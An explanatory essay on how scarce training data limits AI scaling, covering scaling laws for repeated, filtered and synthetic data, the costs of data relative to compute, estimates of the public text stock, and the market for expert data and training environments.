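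Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, give a reason to expect less from repetition at larger scale. They trained hundreds of models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes, and added a penalty to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest version:

Extra loss from repetition = P × R × N/U

R is the number of repeats, N is the parameter count, U is the number of unique tokens, and P is a constant. If the stock of unique tokens is fixed, a model twice as large incurs the same penalty after half as many repeats. If the stock grows in proportion to the model, the penalty for each repeat stays the same, but the benefit shrinks because extra tokens lower the loss less when the model already has many. So the number of worthwhile passes falls as models grow, even if the supply of unique text grows at the same rate.

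This law also changes the advice on how to spend compute. Muennighoff's team recommended putting more of it into extra passes than into extra parameters, while Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer passes. They tested both recommendations with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. A model with the new law's settings, 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, had a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for a model with the older law's 950 million parameters and seven passes. Strong weight decay cut the penalty constant by about 70%, so the apparent limit on repetition depends partly on training settings.

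Xu, Wu and colleagues fitted another formula to the best loss at each of five model sizes and four dataset sizes. They found that extra unique text helps large models more than small ones, whereas the Chinchilla formula gives that text the same value at every model size. In their formula, the unique data needed to keep pace with model size grows as model size to the power of about 1.14. That is between Chinchilla's exponent of about 1 and the 1.3 to 1.45 that Hestness's team found for words when it held the dataset fixed. But the theory behind the formula requires an exponent above 1, so the fit isn't independent evidence that the exponent is above 1.

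### Filtering

A filter scores each document and discards those below a threshold. The score may come from a classifier trained to recognise well-written text or, for captioned pictures, from a model that rates how well the caption matches. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, describe the effect on learning with the formula:

Error = a × n^b + d

Here n is the number of examples the model has trained on, a is a constant, d is the error that remains however long training lasts, and b is a negative number that reflects the quality of the data. Better data makes b more negative, so the error falls faster. If b is −0.2, halving the removable error takes 32 times as many examples, but if b is −0.3, it takes about 10 times as many. Better data would therefore change the exponent, not just the coefficient. But the advantage wears off, because in this law b moves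 closer to zero each time the model trains on the same example again.

One experiment used 128 million captioned pictures from the web. A popular filter kept the 10% whose captions matched best. When training lasted for 128 million examples, or ten passes over the filtered set, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points. Past 450 million examples, or about 35 passes over the filtered set, the model trained on the whole collection did better, after only three or four passes over its data.

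Muennighoff's formula for repeated text gives a feel for the trade-off. Suppose a pool holds 1 trillion tokens and a strict filter keeps 100 billion:

- **Training on 400 billion tokens:** The filtered set needs four passes, worth about 370 billion fresh tokens of its own quality. Filtering pays if a filtered token is worth at least 1.08 unfiltered ones.
- **Training on 4 trillion tokens:** The filtered set needs 40 passes, worth about 1.5 trillion. The whole pool needs only four passes, worth 3.7 trillion. Filtering pays only if a filtered token is worth at least 2.5 unfiltered ones.

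The best filter strictness therefore depends on the compute budget. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) estimates how fast filters should loosen as compute grows. The best share of text to keep grew as compute to the power of 0.25 on one collection of web text and 0.14 on another. At 10^23 FLOP, the projected best shares were 30% and 10%. Under the Chinchilla rule, the tokens needed for training grow faster than either share, at about the square root of compute, so a developer with a fixed pool would have to both loosen the filter and repeat the text more often.

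*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports no clear trend between compute and the best filtering threshold once it allows for noise in the results, and suggests that the other work found one because it relied on extrapolation. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) goes furthest in favour of loosening filters as compute grows. It uses a pool of 670 million tokens of raw web text, of which a standard filter keeps about 2%. A set that small could do worse simply because it runs out, so the researchers also tried filtered sets of several sizes. The whole pool and the more loosely filtered sets still gave better results, given a large enough model and enough training. But long training on such a small pool repeats the text many times, which favours larger sets. The case for looser filtering is much stronger when good text is scarce than when a developer can find more of it.

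### One scarce ingredient

Often only part of the data is scarce. A developer may have plenty of English text but little German, or plenty of web pages but few about mathematics. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) studied such mixtures in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, using more than 2,000 training runs and models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. They found that a model could train on the scarce text 15 to 20 times before its loss on that kind of text began to rise. The usual rule is four passes when all the text is repeated.

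The fresh text in the rest of the mixture explains the difference. If h is the share of training tokens that come from the scarce source, their law for effective data is:

D_eff = (1 − h) × D_total + τ × D_T

The first term counts the plentiful text, which never repeats. D_T is the effective amount of scarce text, which levels off with repetition much as in Muennighoff's formula, and τ is the value of a scarce token relative to a plentiful one. Because the first term keeps growing, the model keeps learning general patterns of language after further repetition of the scarce text adds little. The predicted loss also includes terms for data and model size and a small penalty for a large h.

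With 50 million tokens of German text, the best share of German in training was 9.5% for the smallest model and 1.9% for one with 539 million parameters. Each model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so both shares amount to about 20 passes over the German text. A developer could increase the total data tenfold again to match a model ten times larger, but if the German text didn't grow, 20 passes over it would make up only about 0.2% of training.

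Larger models overfitted the scarce text sooner, but their best results were still better than those of smaller models. In the median case, using this law to choose the share would waste 26% of the training tokens compared with the best possible mixture, while using a law that treats repeated tokens as fresh would waste 88%.

The same experiments included a test of filtering. The top 1% of a web collection contained 26 million tokens and the top 20% contained 982 million. A set drawn from the top 5% gave the best results up to about 5 billion training tokens, after which a set from the top 10% did better. At 30 billion tokens, training on the top 10% set gave a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1%.

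### Rewritten text

Synthetic data is data produced by a program rather than a person. A language model can rewrite an existing document, for example as a tutorial, a table or a list of questions and answers. It can also generate text that has no single original, such as a new mathematics problem.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, put repetition and rewriting into one law. They add D′ derived tokens, which are either repeats or paraphrases, to D fresh ones:

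L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + η × D′)^β

The factor η lies between 0 and 1 and gives the worth of a derived token in fresh ones. It falls as derived tokens pile up:

η = (R*/r) × (1 − e^(−r/R*))

Here r is D′/D, and R* is again a ceiling. No amount of derived text can be worth more than R* times the original stock. Muennighoff's team treated R* as a constant, but in this law it depends on the model and on how much fresh text there is for each parameter:

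R* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

Take a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion fresh tokens, or 20 per parameter, and add 36 billion derived tokens, so that r is 3. For repetition, the fitted constants are ln K = 10.93, ρ = −0.42 and σ = −0.41:

1. ln R* = 10.93 − 0.42 × ln(20) − 0.41 × ln(600 million) = 1.38, so R* is about 4.
2. η = (4/3) × (1 − e^(−3/4)), or about 0.70.
3. The 36 billion repeated tokens are worth about 25 billion fresh ones, and the effective data is about 37 billion.

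For paraphrases, the constants are 30.50, −1.52 and −1.30, which give an R* of only 0.72. The predicted losses are:

| Added to 12 billion fresh tokens | η | Effective data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 12 billion | 2.71 |
| 36 billion tokens of paraphrases | 0.24 | 20 billion | 2.56 |
| Three repeats | 0.70 | 37 billion | 2.44 |
| 36 billion fresh tokens | 1 | 48 billion | 2.40 |

The law's typical error is 2% to 4% of the loss, so the gap between repeats and fresh text in this example is too small to trust. For models below about 50 million parameters, the order reverses and paraphrases work better than repeats.

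The dependence on N has a large effect on long-range forecasts. With 20 fresh tokens per parameter, R* for repetition falls from 4 for a model with 600 million parameters to 0.6 for one with 60 billion. If a developer wants 20 effective tokens per parameter and will repeat data without limit, the equations give a minimum of about 1 billion fresh tokens for the smaller model and 680 billion for the larger. The need for fresh tokens therefore grows about 700-fold when the model grows 100-fold, an exponent of about 1.4. Repetition would then replace most of the fresh data at small scale but a much smaller share at large scale.

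That calculation extrapolates to a model 100 times the size of the largest one used to fit the law, and there are signs that the law overestimates the harm from repeating data at such sizes. For Muennighoff's model with 8.7 billion parameters, the law predicts that four passes over the same text would raise the loss by about 2% compared with fresh text. The measured rise was 0.5%, though on a different collection of text.

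There is also evidence against the law's projection that paraphrases stop helping at about 7 billion parameters. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 22 billion parameters on a mixture in which 32% of the tokens came from rewrites. Its average loss across 16 collections of text was 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for a model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens of natural text alone.

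They had predicted the 32% from much smaller runs. Their law includes the compute used to produce the rewrites. The best share rose from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22. One reason is that the rewriter stayed at 1.7 billion parameters while the trained model grew. For the largest model, producing the rewrites took less than 2% of the compute.

Most of the improvement came from particular kinds of text. On a standard collection of English web pages, rewrites barely changed the loss (0.828 compared with 0.827). On code in 100 programming languages, the loss fell from 1.106 to 0.694, which accounts for a third of the average gain. The rewriter had trained on far more code than the natural text contained, so it probably passed on some of what it had learned from that code. This may explain part of the conflict with the earlier law, and it means the developer was indirectly using the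 rewriter's training data as well.

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues ran a stricter experiment to see what rewriting can do without outside help, using only 5 billion tokens of natural text. The rewriter was the same size as the model being trained and had learned from the same 5 billion tokens. Its only other training was on 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model, which taught it to follow the instructions. Models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters still did better when trained with rewrites than the best models trained on the natural text alone.

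Rewriting helps most once repeating the natural text has begun to harm performance. For the largest of these models, the best share of rewrites in the training data rose from 13% with enough compute for three passes over the natural text to 71% with enough for 24 passes. But on general knowledge and reading questions, training on natural text alone gave better results when there was compute for up to six passes.

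### Generated mathematics

Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, generated new mathematics problems by combining concepts from several web pages and having language models write a question and then an answer. They continued training existing models on up to 4.5 billion tokens of this material. A model with 3 billion parameters reached 60.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and one with 8 billion reached 71.3%. A scaling law fitted to smaller amounts of data predicted both results well.

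The team concluded that gains level off at around 300 billion tokens, a figure they got by extending the curve to 67 times the largest amount tested. The curve assumes a minimum error, so it has to flatten somewhere, and a small mistake in that minimum would move the plateau a long way. The projections also show the smaller model overtaking the larger one at 1 trillion tokens, at 83.1% to 82.6%, which is hard to believe. The experiment is good evidence that generated problems keep helping up to a few billion tokens, but it only weakly supports any estimate of where the gains stop.

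### What derived data can't add

Repeating, filtering and paraphrasing training data can relieve a shortage of text, and sometimes improve its quality, but can't supply information missing from the data. If no training document records where a politician was born, a model can't learn it from more passes over those documents or from filtered or paraphrased versions of them. A model used to paraphrase them may add the birthplace if it learned it elsewhere, but someone still had to collect that other text. The same is true of skills. A thousand rewordings of a manual won't teach a model how a factory's machines behave in ways that the manual leaves out.

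Within those limits, a model can learn more from a fixed stock of data than it does in one round of training. Kim, Kotha and colleagues had a model with 300 million parameters write text, then trained a new model of the same size on that text together with the original data. The new model did clearly better than the first, although the generated text added no new facts. One theory is that separate training runs pick up different patterns in the same data, and that the second model learns the first model's patterns as well as its own. The original data has to stay in the mixture, because models trained mainly on the output of other models can get steadily worse, a problem known as model collapse.

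In mathematics and code, a computer can often check an answer, which loosens the limit. A model can propose a thousand programs, run them all, and train on the ones that pass the tests. The results of those runs need not appear in any human-written text. Jones's Hex networks, for example, learned perfect play from games against themselves. The best move already follows from the rules, just as a theorem follows from its axioms, but a model can't use it until some computation has found it. Language models wrote the answers to the synthetic mathematics problems described above, so the plateau projected for those problems is weak evidence of how far training on checked answers could go.

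Checking has limits. A pass or fail carries little information, as Ord pointed out, and a program can pass weak tests and still be wrong. A checker can also settle only questions that someone can state formally. It can confirm that a proof is valid, but finding out whether a new molecule is toxic or a gripper will hold a wet glass takes measurements, or a simulator built and tested against them. Developers can turn compute into data where checks are reliable and easy to run, but otherwise someone still has to collect it.

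## The price of data and the total bill

If data needs grow in proportion to model size and the price per token stays the same, the cost of computation rises much faster than the cost of data. Public text has kept that price close to zero, but its supply is finite, and developers are already paying for data that the web doesn't contain.

### The square-root argument

Training compute is 6 × N × D, so if D grows in proportion to N, compute grows as N². If unit prices stay fixed, the cost of data therefore grows only as the square root of the cost of compute.

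With 20 tokens per parameter, compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120 × N². Suppose a dollar buys 10^18 FLOP, ten times what Cotra assumed in her video-game example, and a million tokens cost a dollar:

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute bill | Data bill | Data bill ÷ compute bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | $1.2 million | $2 million | 1.7 |
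| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | $120 million | $20 million | 0.17 |
| 10 trillion | 200 trillion | 1.2 × 10^28 | $12 billion | $200 million | 0.017 |

The compute bill grows 10,000-fold, while the data bill grows 100-fold. The argument also holds if the data exponent isn't exactly 1. If the exponent is a, the data bill grows as the compute bill raised to the power a/(1+a), which is 0.44 for a = 0.8 and 0.6 for a = 1.5.

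Past growth roughly fits this pattern. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) takes its figures from Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which also found that the datasets used to train large language models double every eight months. Together, these rates imply that data grew in proportion to compute raised to the power of about 0.6. However, the two trends cover different sets of models, and some of the growth in data came from developers training small models for longer.

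### When prices change

Data and computation cost the same when the price of a token equals the cost of training on it once. For a model with a trillion parameters, that is 6 × 10^12 operations, or $6 per million tokens at the assumed compute price. The next table shows the ratio of the data bill to the compute bill if prices change by a factor of ten each time the model grows tenfold:

| Prices | 100 billion parameters | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |
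|---|---|---|---|
| Both steady | 1.7 | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| Data price rises tenfold at each step | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Compute price falls tenfold at each step | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Both changes together | 1.7 | 17 | 170 |

If training compute grows at the fourfold annual rate mentioned earlier, compute-optimal models double in size each year. If hardware also improves 1.4-fold a year, the data bill grows faster than the compute bill only when the price of data rises by more than about 43% a year.

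Expensive data also changes how much of it a developer should buy. Suppose a fixed sum of money has to pay for both the tokens and the computation. Minimising the loss in the Chinchilla formula under that constraint gives:

D = D₀ × s^(1/β)

D₀ is the compute-optimal dataset for a model of that size when data is free, s is the share of the budget spent on computation, and β is the exponent of the data penalty. If half the budget goes to data, s is 0.5. With the 2024 refit's β of 0.37, the best dataset is then 15% of D₀, or about 3 tokens per parameter instead of 20. High data prices therefore favour a larger model trained on less data.

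### The stock of public text

For most of the history of language models, developers paid little for text beyond the cost of downloading and cleaning it. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the effective stock of public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

That figure counts only text good enough for training, and it includes the benefit of repeating that text, which the team thought multiplied the stock by a factor of two to five. The stock would then contain between 60 and 150 trillion unique tokens. If repetition helps large models less, as Lovelace and colleagues found, the effective stock is smaller.

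The Epoch AI team combined two projections to estimate when developers would use up the stock of text. One extended the historical growth of datasets, and the other calculated dataset size from expected training compute. The combined 80% interval ran from 2026 to 2032. The team thought the stock would be enough for a compute-optimal training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which it expected in 2028.

Training small models on extra data brings forward the date when the available data will be fully used. The team projected that this would happen by 2027 if models were trained at five times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, and by 2025 at 100 times. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 used about ten times the compute-optimal ratio.

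There is some reason to doubt these dates, because the same group predicted in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The group then estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that roughly half of high-quality data had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Researchers later found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. They also found that models could train on the same text several times, which increased the usable supply further.

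Progress could also continue after developers have used all the text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that enlarging models while holding data at 300 trillion tokens would bring gains equivalent to up to 100 times more compute before performance levelled off. They left out private messages because they thought developers were unlikely to use them at scale for legal reasons. They also expected the incentive to find substitutes to grow as text became scarce.

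New text is expensive if someone has to write it to order. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025), Kandpal and Raffel estimated what it would have cost to pay people to write the training data for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Even at low wages, the writing would have cost far more than training the models.

Suppose a writer earns $20 an hour and produces 1,000 words, or about 1,250 tokens, in that time. A million tokens would then cost about $16,000. For a trillion-parameter model, data costs as much as computation when a million tokens cost $6. Paying people to write all 20 trillion tokens for that model would cost $320 billion, compared with $120 million for the computation. Even if people wrote only 1% of the tokens and the rest were free, the data would cost $3.2 billion. The average price of a token can therefore rise sharply even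 when nearly all the tokens are free.

### Experts and practice environments

Developers buy expert data in amounts far smaller than trillions of tokens, and they expect it to be worth more per token. Examples include a lawyer's assessment of a model's answer and a hard problem with a known solution. Developers also buy task environments, which are simulated workplaces where an agent can practise a job and a program or a person can check the result.

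Mercor, founded in 2023, recruits doctors, lawyers, scientists and other specialists for this work. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) summarises a financial document that The Information obtained from the company. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from developers of AI models. Mercor paid about two-thirds of its revenue to the contractors, so the price of this data depends heavily on what specialists earn.

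The company expects its gross margin to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% by 2030. To get there, it would have to charge more per hour of expert work or sell more products that need little of it. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, which makes training environments (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*).

Prices for environments are harder to find. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, counted more than 35 companies selling them. A working copy of a website, where an agent can practise tasks such as ordering food, often cost about $20,000, and OpenAI had bought hundreds. At that price, 300 sites would cost $6 million. Total budgets are much larger. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

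Developers can afford such prices because a model may practise the same task many times. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* works through an example:

1. A model makes 64 attempts at a task, each using 500,000 tokens.
2. At $15 per million tokens, the attempts cost $480.
3. If developers reuse the task in five training runs, the computation costs $2,400 over the task's lifetime.

Mechanize argues that because data and computation complement each other, saving a few hundred dollars by using a poor task wastes the much larger sum spent on practising it. The company sells environments, so it has a financial interest in this conclusion. Its estimate of the lifetime cost of practising a task also depends heavily on the token price, and falls to $240 if a developer's own cost is $1.50 per million tokens. Still, the reasoning explains how a single task can be worth hundreds of dollars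 when a data point in pretraining is worth a tiny fraction of a cent.

### DePue's forecast

In *A Stargate for Data* (2026), the AI researcher Will DePue expects spending on data to grow until it is comparable in importance to spending on computation. He estimates that developers already pay outside suppliers about $7 billion a year, not counting what they spend collecting data themselves, and predicts more than $100 billion a year by 2030.

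The current figure is plausible. Mercor's June 2026 revenue annualises to $2 billion, which matches the rumour DePue repeats, but its revenue for the first half of the year annualises to only about $1.2 billion. Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* cites a Bloomberg report that Scale AI, an older supplier, took in about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025. Several other large suppliers and the environment companies could account for the rest, but no public total confirms this.

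The forecast of $100 billion for 2030 is less well supported. DePue calls growth of more than tenfold "quite reasonable", but a tenfold increase would bring spending to only $70 billion. To reach $100 billion in four years, spending would have to nearly double every year. If the whole industry grew at Mercor's rate of 70% a year, spending would reach about $58 billion.

Demand was still growing in late 2026. Mercor raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion. Its chief executive wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the need for specialised knowledge compounds as models become more capable. Mercor also plans to win more customers in Asia, including Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Revenue is price times quantity, so these figures can't be used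 to work out how fast the price of comparable data is rising.

### Coverage as the limit on automation

DePue argues more broadly that a lack of data will limit how fast AI can automate the economy. He thinks existing training methods, with modest improvements and more computation, are enough for most economically valuable work. But data is lacking on how people do that work, including the software they use, the unwritten procedures and the unusual cases. Much of it is in private files or employees' heads. He expects models to become as good at accounting, law and many medical tasks as they are at programming once they have comparable training data.

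He also expects the value of additional data to rise. A system that does 99% of a job still needs a person for the remaining 1%, so a dataset that closes that gap may be worth far more than one that took the system from 50% to 51%. If so, developers may willingly pay more for each new dataset, and rising prices wouldn't mean data had become unaffordable.

The comparison with programming is the weakest step. Programmers have published an enormous amount of code, but a computer can also test whether code works, and AI companies have had strong reasons to improve at programming first. Accounting has less public data and fewer automatic tests. More records would ease the shortage of data but might not provide more such tests.

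Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* gives some idea of how uneven coverage is. It compares 29 AI benchmarks with the US government's catalogue of 923 occupations and finds that the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 job tasks, or about 5%. They reach 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Benchmarks are tests, not training data, and a model can be good at work that no benchmark measures. Mercor also sells evaluation and training services.

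The catalogue allows a rough estimate of the cost of broad coverage. Suppose each of the 18,797 job tasks needed 1,000 practice tasks, and each practice task cost $2,400, as much as the computation in Mechanize's example. The total would be about $45 billion, or $4.5 billion at $240 per practice task. It is proportional to the number of practice tasks per job task, which nobody has measured, and to the number of job tasks that need their own data. If practice in one occupation carries over to others, the total could be much smaller.

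### Alternatives to buying more data

Developers might find methods that learn more from less data. People need far fewer examples than current models, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, argues that evolution can't have made up the difference by storing knowledge in the genome. The human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. He thinks evolution is more likely to have found good learning rules. His argument suggests that better methods are possible, but not when developers might find them.

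DePue replies that fundamental progress of this kind is slow and unpredictable, and that no method can learn a procedure from data that doesn't contain it. The second point is right, but it doesn't rule out a method that learns a procedure from one recorded example instead of a hundred.

Models could also keep learning after release, inside each customer's own systems, without passing the data back to the developer. One reader of DePue's essay suggests this and expects companies to refuse to let AI developers keep valuable records that help give them an advantage. Owners can also demand more for their data as it becomes scarcer. If models learned inside customers' systems, customers would supply the data in the course of ordinary work. But each company's model would have to learn separately, and the developer couldn't combine what the models had learned.

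Developers who use generated data pay for computation instead of human work. If a model with G parameters generates the tokens and a model with N parameters trains on them, generation costs about 2G/(6N), or G/(3N), times as much as training. If the two models are the same size, generation adds about a third to the training bill. If they are the same size but the developer keeps only one token in ten, generation costs over three times as much as training.

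When the model that generates the data grows along with the model being trained, the price per token rises, and the data bill grows in proportion to the compute bill rather than to its square root. The cost can still be manageable. Interconnects' *We aren't running out of training data* predicted that large companies would spend $10 million or more on computation to create pretraining datasets, a small sum beside DePue's $7 billion.

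Another reader proposed simulations of physical and biological systems, which can produce information that isn't in any text. The reader warned that this works only where scientists understand the system well enough to simulate it. For much of what happens inside a cell, they would first need more measurements.

### Anthropic's compute figures

Forecasts of data demand often start from estimates of training compute, and outside estimates have been too high for at least one leading developer. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP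 to train. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply to that post points out that, given the word "most", the largest models could have used more.

The disclosure gives an upper limit on the tokens in such a run for any assumed ratio of tokens to parameters:

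| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens at 10^26 FLOP | Share of the 300-trillion-token stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 910 billion | 18 trillion | 6% |
| 200 | 290 billion | 58 trillion | 19% |
| 2,000 | 91 billion | 183 trillion | 61% |

At the compute-optimal ratio, the public stock of data is far from exhausted. If training runs began at 10^26 FLOP in 2026 and grew fourfold a year, they would reach Epoch AI's limit of 5 × 10^28 in about 2031 instead of 2028. At the highest ratio in the table, a developer would already be using most of the stock. Anthropic hasn't disclosed its ratio, so we can't tell from the compute figure alone how close it is to running out of data.

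An algorithm that cuts the compute needed for a given result to a quarter also halves the tokens needed, if the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same. But a developer who uses the saved compute to train a stronger model may need as much data as before. Davidson (2026) writes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help more in larger training runs.

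Some of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. They compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer models made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent.

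Their experiment may overstate the role of data for frontier models. Small models have little capacity to spare for useless text, so careful selection helps them more, and many advances in model design matter mainly because they make very large training runs possible. But if much of the gain came from selecting better text from the web, the finite supply of text could eventually slow the progress that has kept compute needs low.

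Recent gains have also shifted the demand for data from text to tasks. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures from Kaplan that show almost the same pretraining loss for OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Yet their scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index were 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than all three but scored only 137. Much of the improvement came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which requires problems to train on and ways to check the answers. A forecast that counts only pretraining tokens would leave out this demand.

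At 10^18 FLOP per dollar, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million, while Anthropic reportedly discussed spending $1 billion on environments in a year. Zhu and Kang's claim that human data probably costs more than compute is therefore believable for a single training run. But data may not cost more overall, because developers also pay for experiments, failed runs and serving customers, and can use the same environments for several models.

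### The price of the next data point

The square-root argument depends on what happens to the price of data as developers collect more, and that differs between domains:

| Kind of data | What one more data point costs | How the price tends to change |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | Almost nothing beyond collection and cleaning | Jumps once developers have used the good text and must license or commission more |
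| Expert work | Specialists' time, plus checking and the supplier's margin | Rises as models master the easier tasks |
| Laboratory measurements | Materials, instruments and staff time | Falls with automation, but hardly at all with cheaper chips |
| Simulated play | Computation | Falls with cheaper chips, rises with larger models or more detailed simulators |

The argument worked well for public text, which was a minor cost. It still works for simulated play in the sense that anyone who can afford the computation can afford the data, because they are largely the same expense. Even where producing the data takes most of the computation, as in Jones's Hex experiments, both costs fall when chips get cheaper.

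The share of the bill that goes to expert work can fall or rise as models improve. A specialist's hour costs roughly the same whatever the size of the model, while a larger model uses more computation on each task, which lowers the data's share. But a more capable model learns little from tasks it can already do. If the next useful task takes a specialist a week instead of an hour, its price rises about 40-fold, and training on it would have to use about 40 times as much computation to keep the data's share the same.

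Laboratory data, unlike public text, can cost far more than the computation used to train on it. Suppose a toxicity test costs $10 per molecule, and a model with 100 million parameters processes each molecule as 50 tokens. Training on the result once takes 3 × 10^10 operations, which cost about three millionths of a cent. The measurement costs over 300 million times as much, so it would still account for nearly all of the total cost if the model were a thousand times larger and went over the data a thousand times. The cost of robot demonstrations, roughly $30 an hour by teleoperation, also depends more on wages and equipment than on chips. In these domains, if the price per measurement stays the same, ten times as much data costs nearly ten times as much.
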